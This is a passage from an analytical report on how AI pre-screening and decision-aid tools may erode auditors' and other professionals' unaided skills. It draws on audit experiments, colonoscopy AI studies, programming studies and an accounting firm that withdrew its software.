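- **Long-term effects.** Continued use of a tool deskills auditors in the area where they use it. If a whole profession relies on such tools for long enough, its knowledge stops advancing.

The extension describes different effects on novices and experts. Novices who use a tool only to get work done build a poorer understanding of the subject, but a tool that shows them how the parts of a problem fit together can improve their understanding. Experts lose skill through what Sutton and colleagues call skill layoffs, periods when the tool does the work without them. They may at first opt out only of cases where they trust the tool, but over time they stop participating, and after a long layoff they are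 closer to novices. According to the extension, tools whose reasoning nobody can inspect make this problem worse for experts because they can't follow how the tool used the information.

Arnold and Sutton's theory assumes that a person and a tool work on each case together, and that the person decides how far to rely on the tool. Pre-screening takes that decision away from the reviewer. When a tool clears 97,070 transactions, the senior auditor has no say in whether to rely on those results. In the theory, her experience gives her some protection because an expert can do simpler tasks without the tool. With pre-screening, her employer has imposed a break from practice, and she gets the same 293 flagged items as everyone else. If the theory is right about such breaks, pre-screening should have a greater effect on experts than the decision aids the theory was designed for.

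Sutton and colleagues write that deskilling "invariably occurs" with prolonged use of intelligent systems in professional work, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Two of the three authors also wrote the original theory. Experiments have given good support to most of its propositions about when people rely on a tool, but far fewer researchers have tested how years of reliance affect a professional's skill.

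### Experiments on auditors who used decision aids

The best-known test on working auditors is in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users* (Dowling, Leech and Moroney, 2008). Audit support systems are programs that lead an auditor through the firm's procedures, and some give much more guidance than others. The researchers asked auditors from three large international firms to list, without using their firm's system, the main business risks common to clients in an industry they knew. Auditors who normally used a system with little guidance listed more of the relevant risks than those whose system gave more.

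These auditors had about six years' experience on average, according to Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2018) in *Can Knowledge Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?*. They read the result as a pattern of deskilling, but it has other possible explanations. The auditors were not randomly assigned to their firms, and a firm that buys a restrictive system may also recruit or train differently. The comparison also lacked scores from before the auditors used their system. After six years, many may never have worked without it, in which case they never learned the skill in the first place. Listing risks from memory is also quite different from finding a false entry in a ledger. Dowling and her co-authors call their evidence preliminary, which seems right.

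Arnold and colleagues describe a similar comparison by Stuart and Prawitt (2012), who tested auditors from two firms, one with much more formal procedures than the other. Both groups did equally well on two simple tasks, but the auditors from the more formal firm did significantly worse on two complex ones. This suggests that any harm may show up only when the work is hard, so a firm that tested its reviewers on easy cases could miss it. But again the firms may have differed in other ways, and this study compared whole ways of working, of which software was only a part.

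McCall, Arnold and Sutton (2008) had novices complete a learning task either by hand or with a knowledge management system, a searchable store of guidance. Those with the system did better while they had it, but significantly worse than the other group once it was taken away. Because both groups were learning the same material, this is more direct evidence of a tool's effect than a comparison between firms. However, it shows novices failing to acquire knowledge rather than experts losing it.

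Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite Seow (2011) on a task closer to looking for faults. Novices who had to explore on their own identified more weaknesses in a company's controls (its internal safeguards against error and fraud) than novices who relied on a system. The second group had the system in front of them during the task, so the result is at least as much evidence of narrowed attention or over-trust as of missing skill.

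These tools guided auditors through work the auditors were still doing, rather than sorting cases before an auditor saw them. That gives auditors more practice than a tool that removes 97% of the transactions. However, a system that prescribes every step can take over some of the diagnosis that a pre-screening tool may leave to the reviewer. The experiments make it plausible that audit technology can weaken auditors' unaided knowledge, but a firm can't use them to estimate how much skill its reviewers will lose from pre-screening.

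### What newcomers no longer learn from

An auditor who joins after the tool is introduced has no earlier reviewing habits to fall back on. A senior colleague who spent five years reading 10,000 transactions a year has seen 49,500 sound ones. In five years with the tool, the newcomer sees 990. At that rate, she would need 50 years to see the 9,900 sound transactions her colleague saw in the first year, although she sees almost as many faults each year as her colleague did. The comparison exaggerates her handicap, because nobody needs 9,900 examples to learn what a normal entry looks like, but she still sees hardly any of the ordinary entries her colleague learned from.

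Routine work also taught auditors things that nobody had planned to teach. Seethamraju and Hecimovic report research by Samiolo and others (2023), who found that junior auditors lose chances to deliberate, make sense of what they see and reflect on it when AI takes over low-value tasks. They also found that auditors need experience of those tasks to use AI well on more valuable ones. A junior who matches hundreds of invoices to payments learns how a company's purchases normally run, and may later notice an unusual one.

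For their own study, Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people, including seven audit partners, four auditors or audit managers and two technology specialists at audit firms. One partner at a Big Four firm described a process in which AI does the first pass on a section of the audit and sends the results to the auditor for review. More than 10,000 people in 14 countries already used the firm's AI platform.

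Another partner said that if firms give AI only small portions of the manual work, the tool won't learn enough to perform well, but if they give it work that requires a lot of judgement, the auditors will lose experience. The partner was relaxed about the simpler tasks, because the skills juniors need for them may become obsolete and juniors are learning plenty of new technical skills anyway.

A skill is obsolete only if nobody will need it when the tool is wrong. Auditors no longer add up long columns of figures by hand, and the profession has not suffered for it, because a spreadsheet adds correctly nearly every time and nobody relies on the auditor to catch its mistakes. But if a pre-screening tool misses 5% of faults, the firm still needs someone who can find a fault without it, and learning to operate the tool doesn't give a junior that ability.

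Seethamraju and Hecimovic observed no loss of competence among the auditors. The firms generally kept AI tools optional and confined them to narrow tasks, and the interviewees thought that training and careful use would contain the risk. These accounts are useful descriptions of early practice but weak evidence about skill, because the interviewees had 12 years' experience on average and had mostly learned before these tools existed, and nobody tested them or their juniors. Seethamraju and Hecimovic say that their picture may be optimistic and that any loss may become visible only as the tools grow more powerful. Studies of trainee endoscopists and of programmers come closer to testing what newcomers fail to learn.

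### Tools that teach

A tool might also teach the skills it displaces, since it can explain every case to every junior, which an experienced colleague can't do. Expert systems once attracted interest for this reason. Changchit and Holsapple (2004) cite several studies in which people who practised making decisions with such a system made better and faster decisions than people who had practised without one.

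Arnold and colleagues tested this with 67 accountants who specialised in insolvency, the work of taking over a company in financial trouble and deciding whether to close, sell or rescue it. The accountants had an average of 21 months' experience in the field. Over three days, they used an expert system called INSOLVE to work through six cases based on real ones.

The system had four versions. Some arranged 25 pieces of information on the screen the way 14 experts grouped them, and the others listed them alphabetically. Some versions showed explanations automatically, starting with definitions and moving on to strategy as the training advanced, while the rest left users to look them up.

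Before and after the training, the accountants arranged the same 25 items on a screen to show which belonged together. Arnold and colleagues scored each arrangement from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the experts' map, and treated a score above 0.3 as strong agreement.

| Version of the system | Score after training | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical list, explanations on request | 0.197 | −0.015 |
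| Alphabetical list, automatic explanations | 0.248 | +0.018 |
| Experts' layout, explanations on request | 0.272 | +0.024 |
| Experts' layout, automatic explanations | 0.274 | +0.036 |

The experts' layout helped, but the evidence that automatic explanations helped is weaker. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten, and adding the explanations to the experts' layout changed the results very little. The firms chose which session their staff attended, so the four groups may have differed from the start, although the analysis adjusted for their first scores. People who had spent three days looking at the experts' layout may also have remembered some of it when they arranged the items themselves.

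Even if the benefit is real, a closer match to an expert's map does not necessarily mean a higher catch rate. Earlier studies of explanations, including work by Mascha and by Smedley and Sutton, focused on knowledge of facts and rules, the part of a reviewer's skill that pre-screening threatens least.

The accountants also practised the whole task, which is far more than a reviewer of flagged items does. For each decision they studied interviews and financial statements and made their own recommendation before INSOLVE gave its advice. Then they revised the recommendation, wrote down their reasons and learned what the manager in charge had decided. A firm could build a pre-screening tool that works this way, but it would save less time.

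Arnold and colleagues note that people rarely use explanations if doing so takes effort, and many current AI tools offer little explanation. Seethamraju and Hecimovic point out that a model may list outliers but be unable to explain why they are outliers or what auditors should look for. Better explanations would help a junior auditor diagnose the items that reach her, but they would teach her much less about ordinary entries unless the tool also showed her some of the transactions it had cleared.

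## What studies show about performance once the tool is taken away

Colonoscopy offers the closest thing to a direct test of deskilling, because doctors can do the same examination with or without an AI tool. The doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The software draws a box on the live video around anything that resembles a growth.

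Hospitals often track a doctor's adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. This doesn't measure her catch rate, the share of patients with adenomas in whom she finds one, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that she missed. If 40% of patients have an adenoma and she finds one in 28% of all patients, her catch rate is 70%. If her detection rate then falls to 22%, her catch rate may have dropped to 55%, or it may be unchanged because only about 31% of her latest patients had an adenoma.

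### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. From then on, the software turned on automatically on randomly scheduled dates and stayed off on others. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the tool-off days in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived, while the doctors got used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

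In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had performed between 100 and 1,000. The Norwegian team counted polyps (any growths on the bowel lining) that the doctor judged to be at least 5 mm across, which differs from what the other study counted. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies.

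| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Colonoscopies without AI, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 | 678 and 476 |
| What counts as a find | Adenoma of any size | Polyp of 5 mm or more | Polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection rate with AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Detection rate without AI, afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
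| Odds ratio, afterwards against before | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The odds of a find are the number of colonoscopies with one divided by the number without. An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors found less after using AI than before. The brackets show the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fits the data. The Polish interval lies below 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall. Both Norwegian intervals include 1. The Polish odds ratio also adjusts for the patients' age, sex and worrying symptoms, while the Norwegian ones adjust only for which doctor did the procedure.

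### Other explanations for the Polish fall

Doctors found adenomas in about a quarter of the Polish patients, so the prevalence effect can't explain the result, but haste might. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more patients from the waiting list. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking at the bowel, so there is no way to check whether they had enough time for a fair test of their unaided skill.

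The later patients were also younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, and doctors found adenomas in only 14.8% of patients under 60, compared with 35.6% of those aged 60 or over. But more of the later patients were men, who have adenomas more often. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the odds ratio, so these differences don't explain the fall in detection. However, the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients, so the groups may have differed in ways that no adjustment could correct.

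The two centres with the highest initial detection rates, 39.7% and 29.4%, had the largest falls, of 12.1 and 8.4 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the other centres had less room to fall because they started lower, but they also mention regression to the mean. A centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three, regardless of the tools it uses.

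*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published criticism of the study. One objection is that two other measures, adenomas per colonoscopy and advanced adenomas per colonoscopy, did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds because both estimates were imprecise. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate, but the estimate was too imprecise to exclude chance. Advanced adenomas held steady at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but there were so few of them that the data also fit a fall of nearly half.

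The detection rate on days with AI was 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% on tool-off days in the same months but lower than the 28.4% before the software arrived. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) calls the first gap a "tool-removal cost". It measures how much the tool helps now, not how much skill has been lost. A person who gains three points from a tool will drop three points without it, even if her own ability never changed. For deskilling, the relevant comparison is 28.4% with 22.4%, but the two periods had different workloads and patients. The lower rate on AI days than before the software arrived could mean that the doctors had got worse, or that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

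The doctors also had little time to forget anything. The analysis includes 734 colonoscopies with AI, about 39 per doctor, and the doctors continued to perform nearly half of their procedures without it. People with 28 years' experience are unlikely to have lost the ability to recognise an adenoma in three months under those conditions. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would endanger patients, but it is a change in effort more than a loss of ability. It resembles automation complacency that persists when the tool is off.

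### Whether Norway rules out a fall of that size

For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian result rules out a fall as large as the Polish estimate at the 95% confidence level, because the Polish odds ratio of 0.69 is below the Norwegian interval, which starts at 0.76. The Norwegian result does not rule out a smaller fall that would still matter. From the Norwegians' starting rate of 28.3%, an odds ratio of 0.69 would mean a fall to about 21.4%, and an odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall to about 23.1%.

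| Odds ratio applied to a starting rate of 28.3% | Best estimate afterwards | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | 21.4% | 17.3% to 26.0% |
| Norwegian, experienced doctors | 26.8% | 23.1% to 30.6% |

Both studies are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 24%. The gap between their results might be partly due to chance. If AI had the same true effect in both countries, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 14, based on a rough calculation from the two intervals.

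The Norwegian interval may also be too narrow, since it is based on only six experienced doctors, whose results changed by very different amounts. After using AI, three found less and three found more. One doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, though the 27.7% comes from 47 colonoscopies. A different six doctors could easily have produced an average a few points higher or lower.

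The less experienced group's detection rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3% almost entirely because doctors who had started with higher rates did a larger share of the colonoscopies in the last phase. Three of the seven doctors, all of whom had started with below-average rates, performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in that phase. If every doctor had kept the same rate as in the first phase, the group's overall rate would still have risen to 35.8%. The odds ratio is close to 1 because it compares each doctor with herself.

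Even with that figure, these doctors could have lost a little skill. Their patients' median age rose from 56 to 61, and the share with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom the doctors found fewer polyps, fell from 26% to 15%. Both changes would push the detection rate up, and the odds ratio doesn't adjust for either. The doctors also gained about 17 months' experience between the first phase and the last. Some might have improved over that time without any AI, so an unchanged detection rate could still be lower than they would have reached without it.

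### Why the two results may differ

The Polish doctors switched back and forth between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may be temporary and fade once the tool is gone. Most of the experienced Norwegians performed more than 100 colonoscopies in the last phase, so a doctor could have done badly in the first 20 and then recovered, with little change in her average. This matters to employers because a one-day outage is more like the Polish doctors' days without AI, and reviewers would have no time to recover.

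The choice of outcome could also affect how much skill loss a study finds. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, colonoscopy software helped doctors mainly with adenomas smaller than 10 mm, including many of 5 mm or less. If doctors also lose the most skill at detecting the smallest growths, the Norwegian measure would miss much of the loss because it ignores polyps under 5 mm. The measure also depends on the doctor's own estimate of size, whereas only a laboratory can confirm an adenoma.

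The experienced Norwegians performed about 181 colonoscopies each with the software, several times as many as the Polish doctors. If lack of practice had caused the Polish fall, the Norwegians' performance should have fallen further. It didn't, which is another reason to suspect effort, patients or workload in Poland.

Finally, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the tool. Their detection rate was no better with it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively. A doctor who ignores the boxes on the screen still does all the work herself and has little reason to lose skill. The result would then be reassuring about those six doctors, but weak evidence about people who depend on their tools.

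A third colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, also found no decline. Pedersen and colleagues describe it as showing that detection rates without AI did not fall over three years, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, so the result can't separate the effect of the software from that of ordinary experience.

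### People who learn with an AI tool

Doctors who train with the software may even become better at working without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three new endoscopists who had trained with AI with three who had trained conventionally at the same Polish centre. All six had completed at least 500 supervised procedures, and each then performed 1,000 colonoscopies without AI.

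Doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for those trained without it. They also found more sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%), which are flat and easy to overlook. Orzeszko and colleagues think that the trainees learned to inspect the bowel thoroughly by responding to frequent alerts, and that even false alarms helped because trainees had to look closely to dismiss them. The AI-trained doctors did spend about a minute longer looking, although inspection times were missing for 38% of the procedures.

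The reported interval for the difference in adenoma detection, 2.9 to 7.6 points, understates the uncertainty because it reflects the 6,000 patients but not the variation among the six doctors. The experienced Norwegians' detection rates ranged from 11.6% to 37.3% before they used any AI, so two groups of three doctors could differ by five points for reasons unrelated to their training. The trainees also had various mentors and were not randomly assigned to a training method, and there is no record of how well they detected adenomas during training. The study shows that training with AI need not produce poor unaided performance, but it is weak evidence of an improvement.

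*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a better-controlled experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and randomly assigned half of them to work with an AI assistant. Everyone could search the web and read instructions. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%.

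The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding what was wrong with a piece of code. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that chance alone would produce an overall difference this large about one time in a hundred, and that the AI users did not finish significantly faster. People who delegated the work to the assistant scored lowest, but they chose to work that way, so they may have differed from the other participants from the start.

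Shen and Tamkin tested people learning an unfamiliar software library, so their result shows a failure to learn a skill during one session rather than the loss of an existing one. This matters for code review because a junior who builds a program with an assistant may later have to find the errors in similar code. A short quiz straight after the session can't show whether the gap would persist or close after a few weeks of ordinary work.

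*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) followed learners for longer and tested them twice. In the study, 29 programming students worked with AI and 26 worked without it. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the AI users could accurately recall a line of the code they had handed in, compared with 85% of the others. At the later test, 41% of the AI users could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. The students without AI had worked nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, which probably explains some of their advantage.

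Other learners have done better with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised their scores on a later test, taken without it, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access. As in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people had chosen how to use the assistant, but both results suggest that learners benefit from a tool when they still do the thinking.

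Part of any drop in performance may also come from a loss of patience. In the reading experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had just had AI help solved 76% of the final problems without it, while people who had never had help solved 89%. The first group also skipped more problems. The experiment was too short for people to lose their reading skills, so something else must have caused the difference. The Polish doctors may have reacted similarly on days without the tool.

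### Longer use in other occupations

Few people in these experiments had used a tool for long. Lenharo reports a case much closer to auditing, published in 2018 by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila. A group of accountants had relied on an automated accounting system for more than ten years. When their employer took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

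The system did not use AI, and it did the accountants' tasks for them instead of sorting their cases. One group also can't show how common such losses are. Still, the accountants worked with figures and rules in a related profession, and they had lost knowledge they needed. Forgetting is also a far more plausible explanation after a decade of disuse than after three months.

Airline pilots have used automation for even longer. According to Trattner, Casner and colleagues (2014) found that skills pilots rarely practise had deteriorated in the automated cockpit, especially cognitive ones such as navigating and recalling procedures. The steeper loss in cognitive skills is consistent with the decay studies that Arthur and colleagues pooled, and it is worrying for auditors, whose work is almost entirely cognitive. But auditors can look up a procedure they have forgotten, and they don't have to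 keep track of a moving aircraft in real time as pilots do.

The skill of checking other people's work has received less attention. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes dosimetrists, who plan radiation doses for cancer patients, after their hospital introduced AI planning. The researchers concluded that the dosimetrists had become worse at planning by hand and at checking the quality of plans. The evidence was staff accounts and an informal workshop exercise in which a couple of dosimetrists tried to produce a plan from scratch. This is enough to justify a proper test, but not to estimate how much skill a hospital's staff have lost.

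The closest evidence for fact-checkers and content moderators comes from a four-week study of people judging news items. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), Rani and colleagues had participants discuss the items with an AI system. Their judgements improved while they had its help. But when they judged new items without it immediately afterwards, their accuracy declined from week to week. They got worse at spotting fake items, while recognising real ones about as well as before.

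If auditors changed in the same way, they would still pass sound transactions correctly but miss more false ones. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy could overlook the change, because nearly all transactions are sound. But Trattner points out that the experiment had no group that went without AI for the four weeks, so the change may have come from harder later items or fatigue. The participants were also not professional moderators.

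Some experiments find no harm. Trattner cites one by Karny and colleagues (2024), in which people made a series of decisions in a changing situation. They did better with AI, and once it was removed they did neither better nor worse than before they had it. A tool's lasting effect seems to depend on what the person still does while using it, and colonoscopy and pre-screening differ most in that respect.

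### How far the results carry over to auditors

A doctor using colonoscopy software still guides the camera through the whole bowel and sees every stretch of healthy lining. An auditor is in much the same position when her tool marks passages in a contract she reads anyway. But pre-screening that removes cases, so that she receives only flagged journal entries, takes away most of that practice.

The Norwegian result therefore offers little reassurance about pre-screening. It suggests that experienced people can use a marking tool for some months without a large loss of skill, provided they keep searching. The study did not test the main worry about triage, because its participants never stopped searching.

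The Polish fall of about a fifth doesn't carry over directly to auditors' catch rate, because auditors work on different material, can go back over a document, and can ask a colleague when they are unsure. But if the fall was real and came from reduced effort, an audit firm should expect something similar on the day its tool fails, because its reviewers will also be used to having help. Any skill they had lost through lack of practice would make the fall larger.

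In one respect, auditors face a harder change than the doctors did, because faults become much rarer among their cases when a pre-screening tool stops. A colonoscopy patient is about as likely to have an adenoma whether the software is on or off. People tend to miss more faults when faults are rare (the prevalence effect), and this adds to any loss of effort or skill. Colonoscopy studies don't capture this effect, so they may understate how much auditors' performance drops in an outage.

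Orzeszko and colleagues' encouraging result depends on feedback that triage doesn't give. When a trainee overlooks a growth, a box on the screen immediately shows her what she missed. An audit tool could do the same if juniors read the whole file before seeing the tool's marks. But if the tool forwards only flagged items, juniors never see the cleared ones, so they can't learn from what they would have overlooked there or find out what the tool's own misses look like.

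Shen and Tamkin's experiment is closer to audit work, since programmers, like auditors, read a text and work out what is wrong with it. Together with the earlier experiments on novices and decision aids, it is reasonable evidence that juniors who let a tool do the work will be worse at diagnosing errors without it. This evidence applies best to tools that draft a verdict or write code. With a triage tool, reviewers still diagnose the flagged items themselves, so juniors would still practise the skill in which the programmers did worst. They would not practise searching for problems, a skill the experiment did not test.

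For experienced auditors, the evidence is much less settled. The studies of accountants and pilots show that professionals can lose skills they stop using, and the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether a few months with a marking tool does any harm. None of these people had spent years seeing only the cases a tool had picked out. A larger loss is reasonable to expect under that arrangement because it removes more practice, but this is an inference from how skills fade, and none of these studies measured it.

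*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes an experiment that could distinguish deskilling from other causes of a drop in performance. Researchers would measure each team's skill at the start, then introduce a checking tool to one team after another, in random order, until all of them had it. At intervals they would take the tool away and test the teams on cases with a known answer or on real cases with known errors planted among them. Partway through the rollout, some teams would have used the tool for a long time and others not at all. A general change in workload or in the kind of cases would affect both groups, so it could not be mistaken for deskilling. The Polish study had no such comparison.

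The design would also need a few teams to work without the tool for some weeks, as in the Norwegian study, so that researchers can tell lost skill from a slow start.

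## Why the loss stays hidden until the tool fails

Employers rarely switch off a tool to find out how well their staff manage without it. The accounting firm mentioned earlier discovered by accident, when it replaced a program to simplify its IT systems, that its accountants had forgotten how to carry out one complex accounting process by hand. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, reconstructed what had happened from 25 interviews with 16 people: 13 at the firm, two at the company that made the program and one at the national association of accounting firms.

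### An accounting firm that withdrew its software

The firm, which the researchers call AccComp, is based in Northern Europe and has nearly 1,000 employees. It keeps the books of other companies, including records of their fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars. Depreciation is the accounting method of spreading the cost of each asset over the years a company uses it. In AccComp's country, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the depreciation it reports for tax, and an accountant has to track the difference. Otherwise it builds up over the years until its source is hard to trace.

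AccComp's accountants did much of this work by hand until 2008, when the firm adopted a specialised program. From then on they entered each asset's price and a depreciation method, and the program did the rest. Its report looked just like the tax office's form, and the program also kept up with changes in the law and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask.

The accountants were still legally responsible for the reports, but over the next seven years they stopped doing most of their checks. They rarely pressed the key that showed how the program had reached a figure. One often stopped paying attention during training on new rules because the program already contained those rules. The accountants sent reports to the tax agency without examining them, and when the agency asked about an unclear item, one accountant pasted in the program's answer.

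AccComp tried to preserve some expertise by making one accountant, the "key user", responsible for attending outside courses and teaching the others. But the firm only encouraged the others to attend courses, and nobody tested what they knew.

In 2015, AccComp's managers decided to move all accounting to one standard system. It had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do that work in Excel. The managers had not realised how much the old program did. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, reports that the accountants struggled to say which features they needed because they did not know that the program had been carrying out some of the steps. People had described the function that allocated the differences in depreciation as a luxury, and the firm left it out.

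The key user disliked the decision and left soon afterwards. Some months after the change, clients and the tax agency began asking why figures in the balance sheets did not match. They did not match because nobody had been making the allocations. AccComp had to hire consultants from the old program's maker, who traced the differences and produced correct tax reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions, and recalled a client asking how it could trust AccComp's figures now.

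The accountants then had to relearn the work. They studied old client records that they could still open in the program, reconstructed its method from its spreadsheets, and read the tax rules. AccComp ran workshops on example cases and made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving. This improvement took much longer than the hour or so a rusty reviewer might need to readjust, so the problem was more than a brief adjustment period.

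### How reliance on a tool reinforces itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a diagram of feedback loops, in which the effects of a change come back to strengthen or weaken it. The diagram starts with an accountant who has a burdensome task. She can work through it carefully until she becomes good at it, which takes time, or she can leave it to software, which helps immediately.

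In the individual loop, relying on the software makes the user complacent. She pays less attention to the calculations, the law and the finished report, and her skill declines. The task then becomes harder to do without the software, which gives her another reason to rely on it.

In the organisational loop, the firm benefits from the time she saves. Its results are good and nothing seems to go wrong, so managers see no business case for enforcing training. The staff then have even less reason to work carefully, and their skills decline further. AccComp's team leader, who had introduced the program, said nobody had recognised the danger while it was in use.

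A better program makes both loops stronger. AccComp's program was reliable and could handle complicated cases, which encouraged people to depend on it. Its explanations probably did too, because the accountants knew they could look up the reasoning if they needed to and so felt safe not reading it. A tool that explains itself may therefore fail to keep its users skilled, because the explanations help only if people read them.

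The 2018 paper calls this latent deskilling, a loss of skill that nobody else sees while the automation is running and that even the person affected sometimes doesn't notice. For the firm, it is a latent risk, a weakness that does no visible harm until some other event exposes it. At AccComp, that event was a decision about IT systems, made by managers who had no idea it would test anyone's skill.

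The diagram shows which way each influence runs but not how strong it is or how quickly it works, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues say they cannot tell when the skills were lost. The professional accountants they asked to assess the diagram found it understandable and relevant to their work. Their assessment makes the diagram plausible but doesn't test whether the loops operate elsewhere. Outside pressure may interrupt the organisational loop. The researchers give the example of hospitals, where society expects staff to stay competent whatever the software can do.

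Pre-screening would change the individual loop, because a reviewer who never receives the items the AI has cleared loses practice at searching, however conscientious she is. AccComp's accountants, by contrast, could have kept checking the program's work but chose not to. The organisational loop would stay the same, because managers of an audit firm with good results would have as little reason to pay for training as AccComp's managers had.

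### How much the case can prove

Only four of the 16 people interviewed had experienced the loss themselves. The researchers first visited in November 2016, after the firm had withdrawn the program, so they relied on people's memories and had no earlier test scores for comparison. Some dates are also uncertain. The 2018 paper says the firm used the program from 2005 to 2015, but the 2023 article gives seven years, starting in 2008. One accountant in the 2018 paper says it took a year to notice the missing allocations, but the paper also mentions two years without any.

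Deskilling caused only part of the trouble. According to the 2018 paper, one of the accountants had never done fixed-asset work before the program arrived, so she had never learned the skill. The key user's departure removed knowledge that the others had stopped maintaining. The switch to Excel would have meant more work and some mistakes even if nobody had forgotten anything.

Still, the accountants left out the allocations because they didn't know this required step existed, which is hard to blame on haste or inattention. The case is good evidence that a professional firm can lose an ability it is paid to have without anyone noticing for years. It is much weaker evidence about AI pre-screening, because the program followed fixed rules and did the calculations itself instead of selecting cases for people to review.

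The loss might also never have mattered if AccComp had kept the program. Its accounting manager pointed out that profit margins in outsourced accounting are thin and that manual fixed-asset work uses them up, so he saw the future in automation. But he also said he could never undervalue know-how, since someone has to notice when the software calculates something wrong. That ability is even more important with a pre-screening tool that misses a known share of problems, because the firm needs it even when the tool is working normally.

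### The same results from strong and weak reviewers

AccComp's reports remained correct because the program produced them. A pre-screening tool can hide a loss of skill in a similar way, as the hypothetical audit of 100,000 transactions shows. The tool flags 950 of the 1,000 faulty transactions. Suppose the reviewers confirm 98% of those, instead of the 90% assumed earlier. The joint catch rate is then 0.95 × 0.98, or 93.1%, regardless of how well the reviewers could find faults without the tool.

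| | Unaided skill of 80% | Unaided skill of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found with the tool on | 931 | 931 |
| Joint catch rate | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| Faults found with the tool off | 800 | 600 |
| Faults missed with the tool off | 200 | 400 |

This assumes that weaker reviewers are just as good at confirming flags. That is reasonable if they have mainly lost the ability to search, since they still judge flagged items every day. They could even reach 100% by agreeing with every flag, but they would also send 1,980 sound transactions for further investigation. If their judgement of flagged items had declined too, the joint catch rate would fall and part of the loss would show.

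A short outage may not expose the loss either. Suppose the tool is down for 1% of the year, and the reviewers have to search 1,000 transactions containing ten faults. They would find about eight if they catch 80% of faults unaided, and about six if they catch 60%. The catch rate for the whole year would be 93.0% in the first case and 92.8% in the second, a difference nobody would notice. Reviewers who catch 60% on average would also find at least eight of the ten by chance about one time in six. In a real outage, the firm wouldn't know how many faults there were, only how many its reviewers had reported.

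Because of the lost skill, this firm would miss an average of two more faults a year during outages, far fewer than the 50 that the tool misses when it is working. That might not justify much training for a firm that expects only brief outages and can wait for a repair. The loss matters more if an outage lasts months, if the firm gives up the tool, as AccComp did, or if it relies on its reviewers to check what the tool has cleared.

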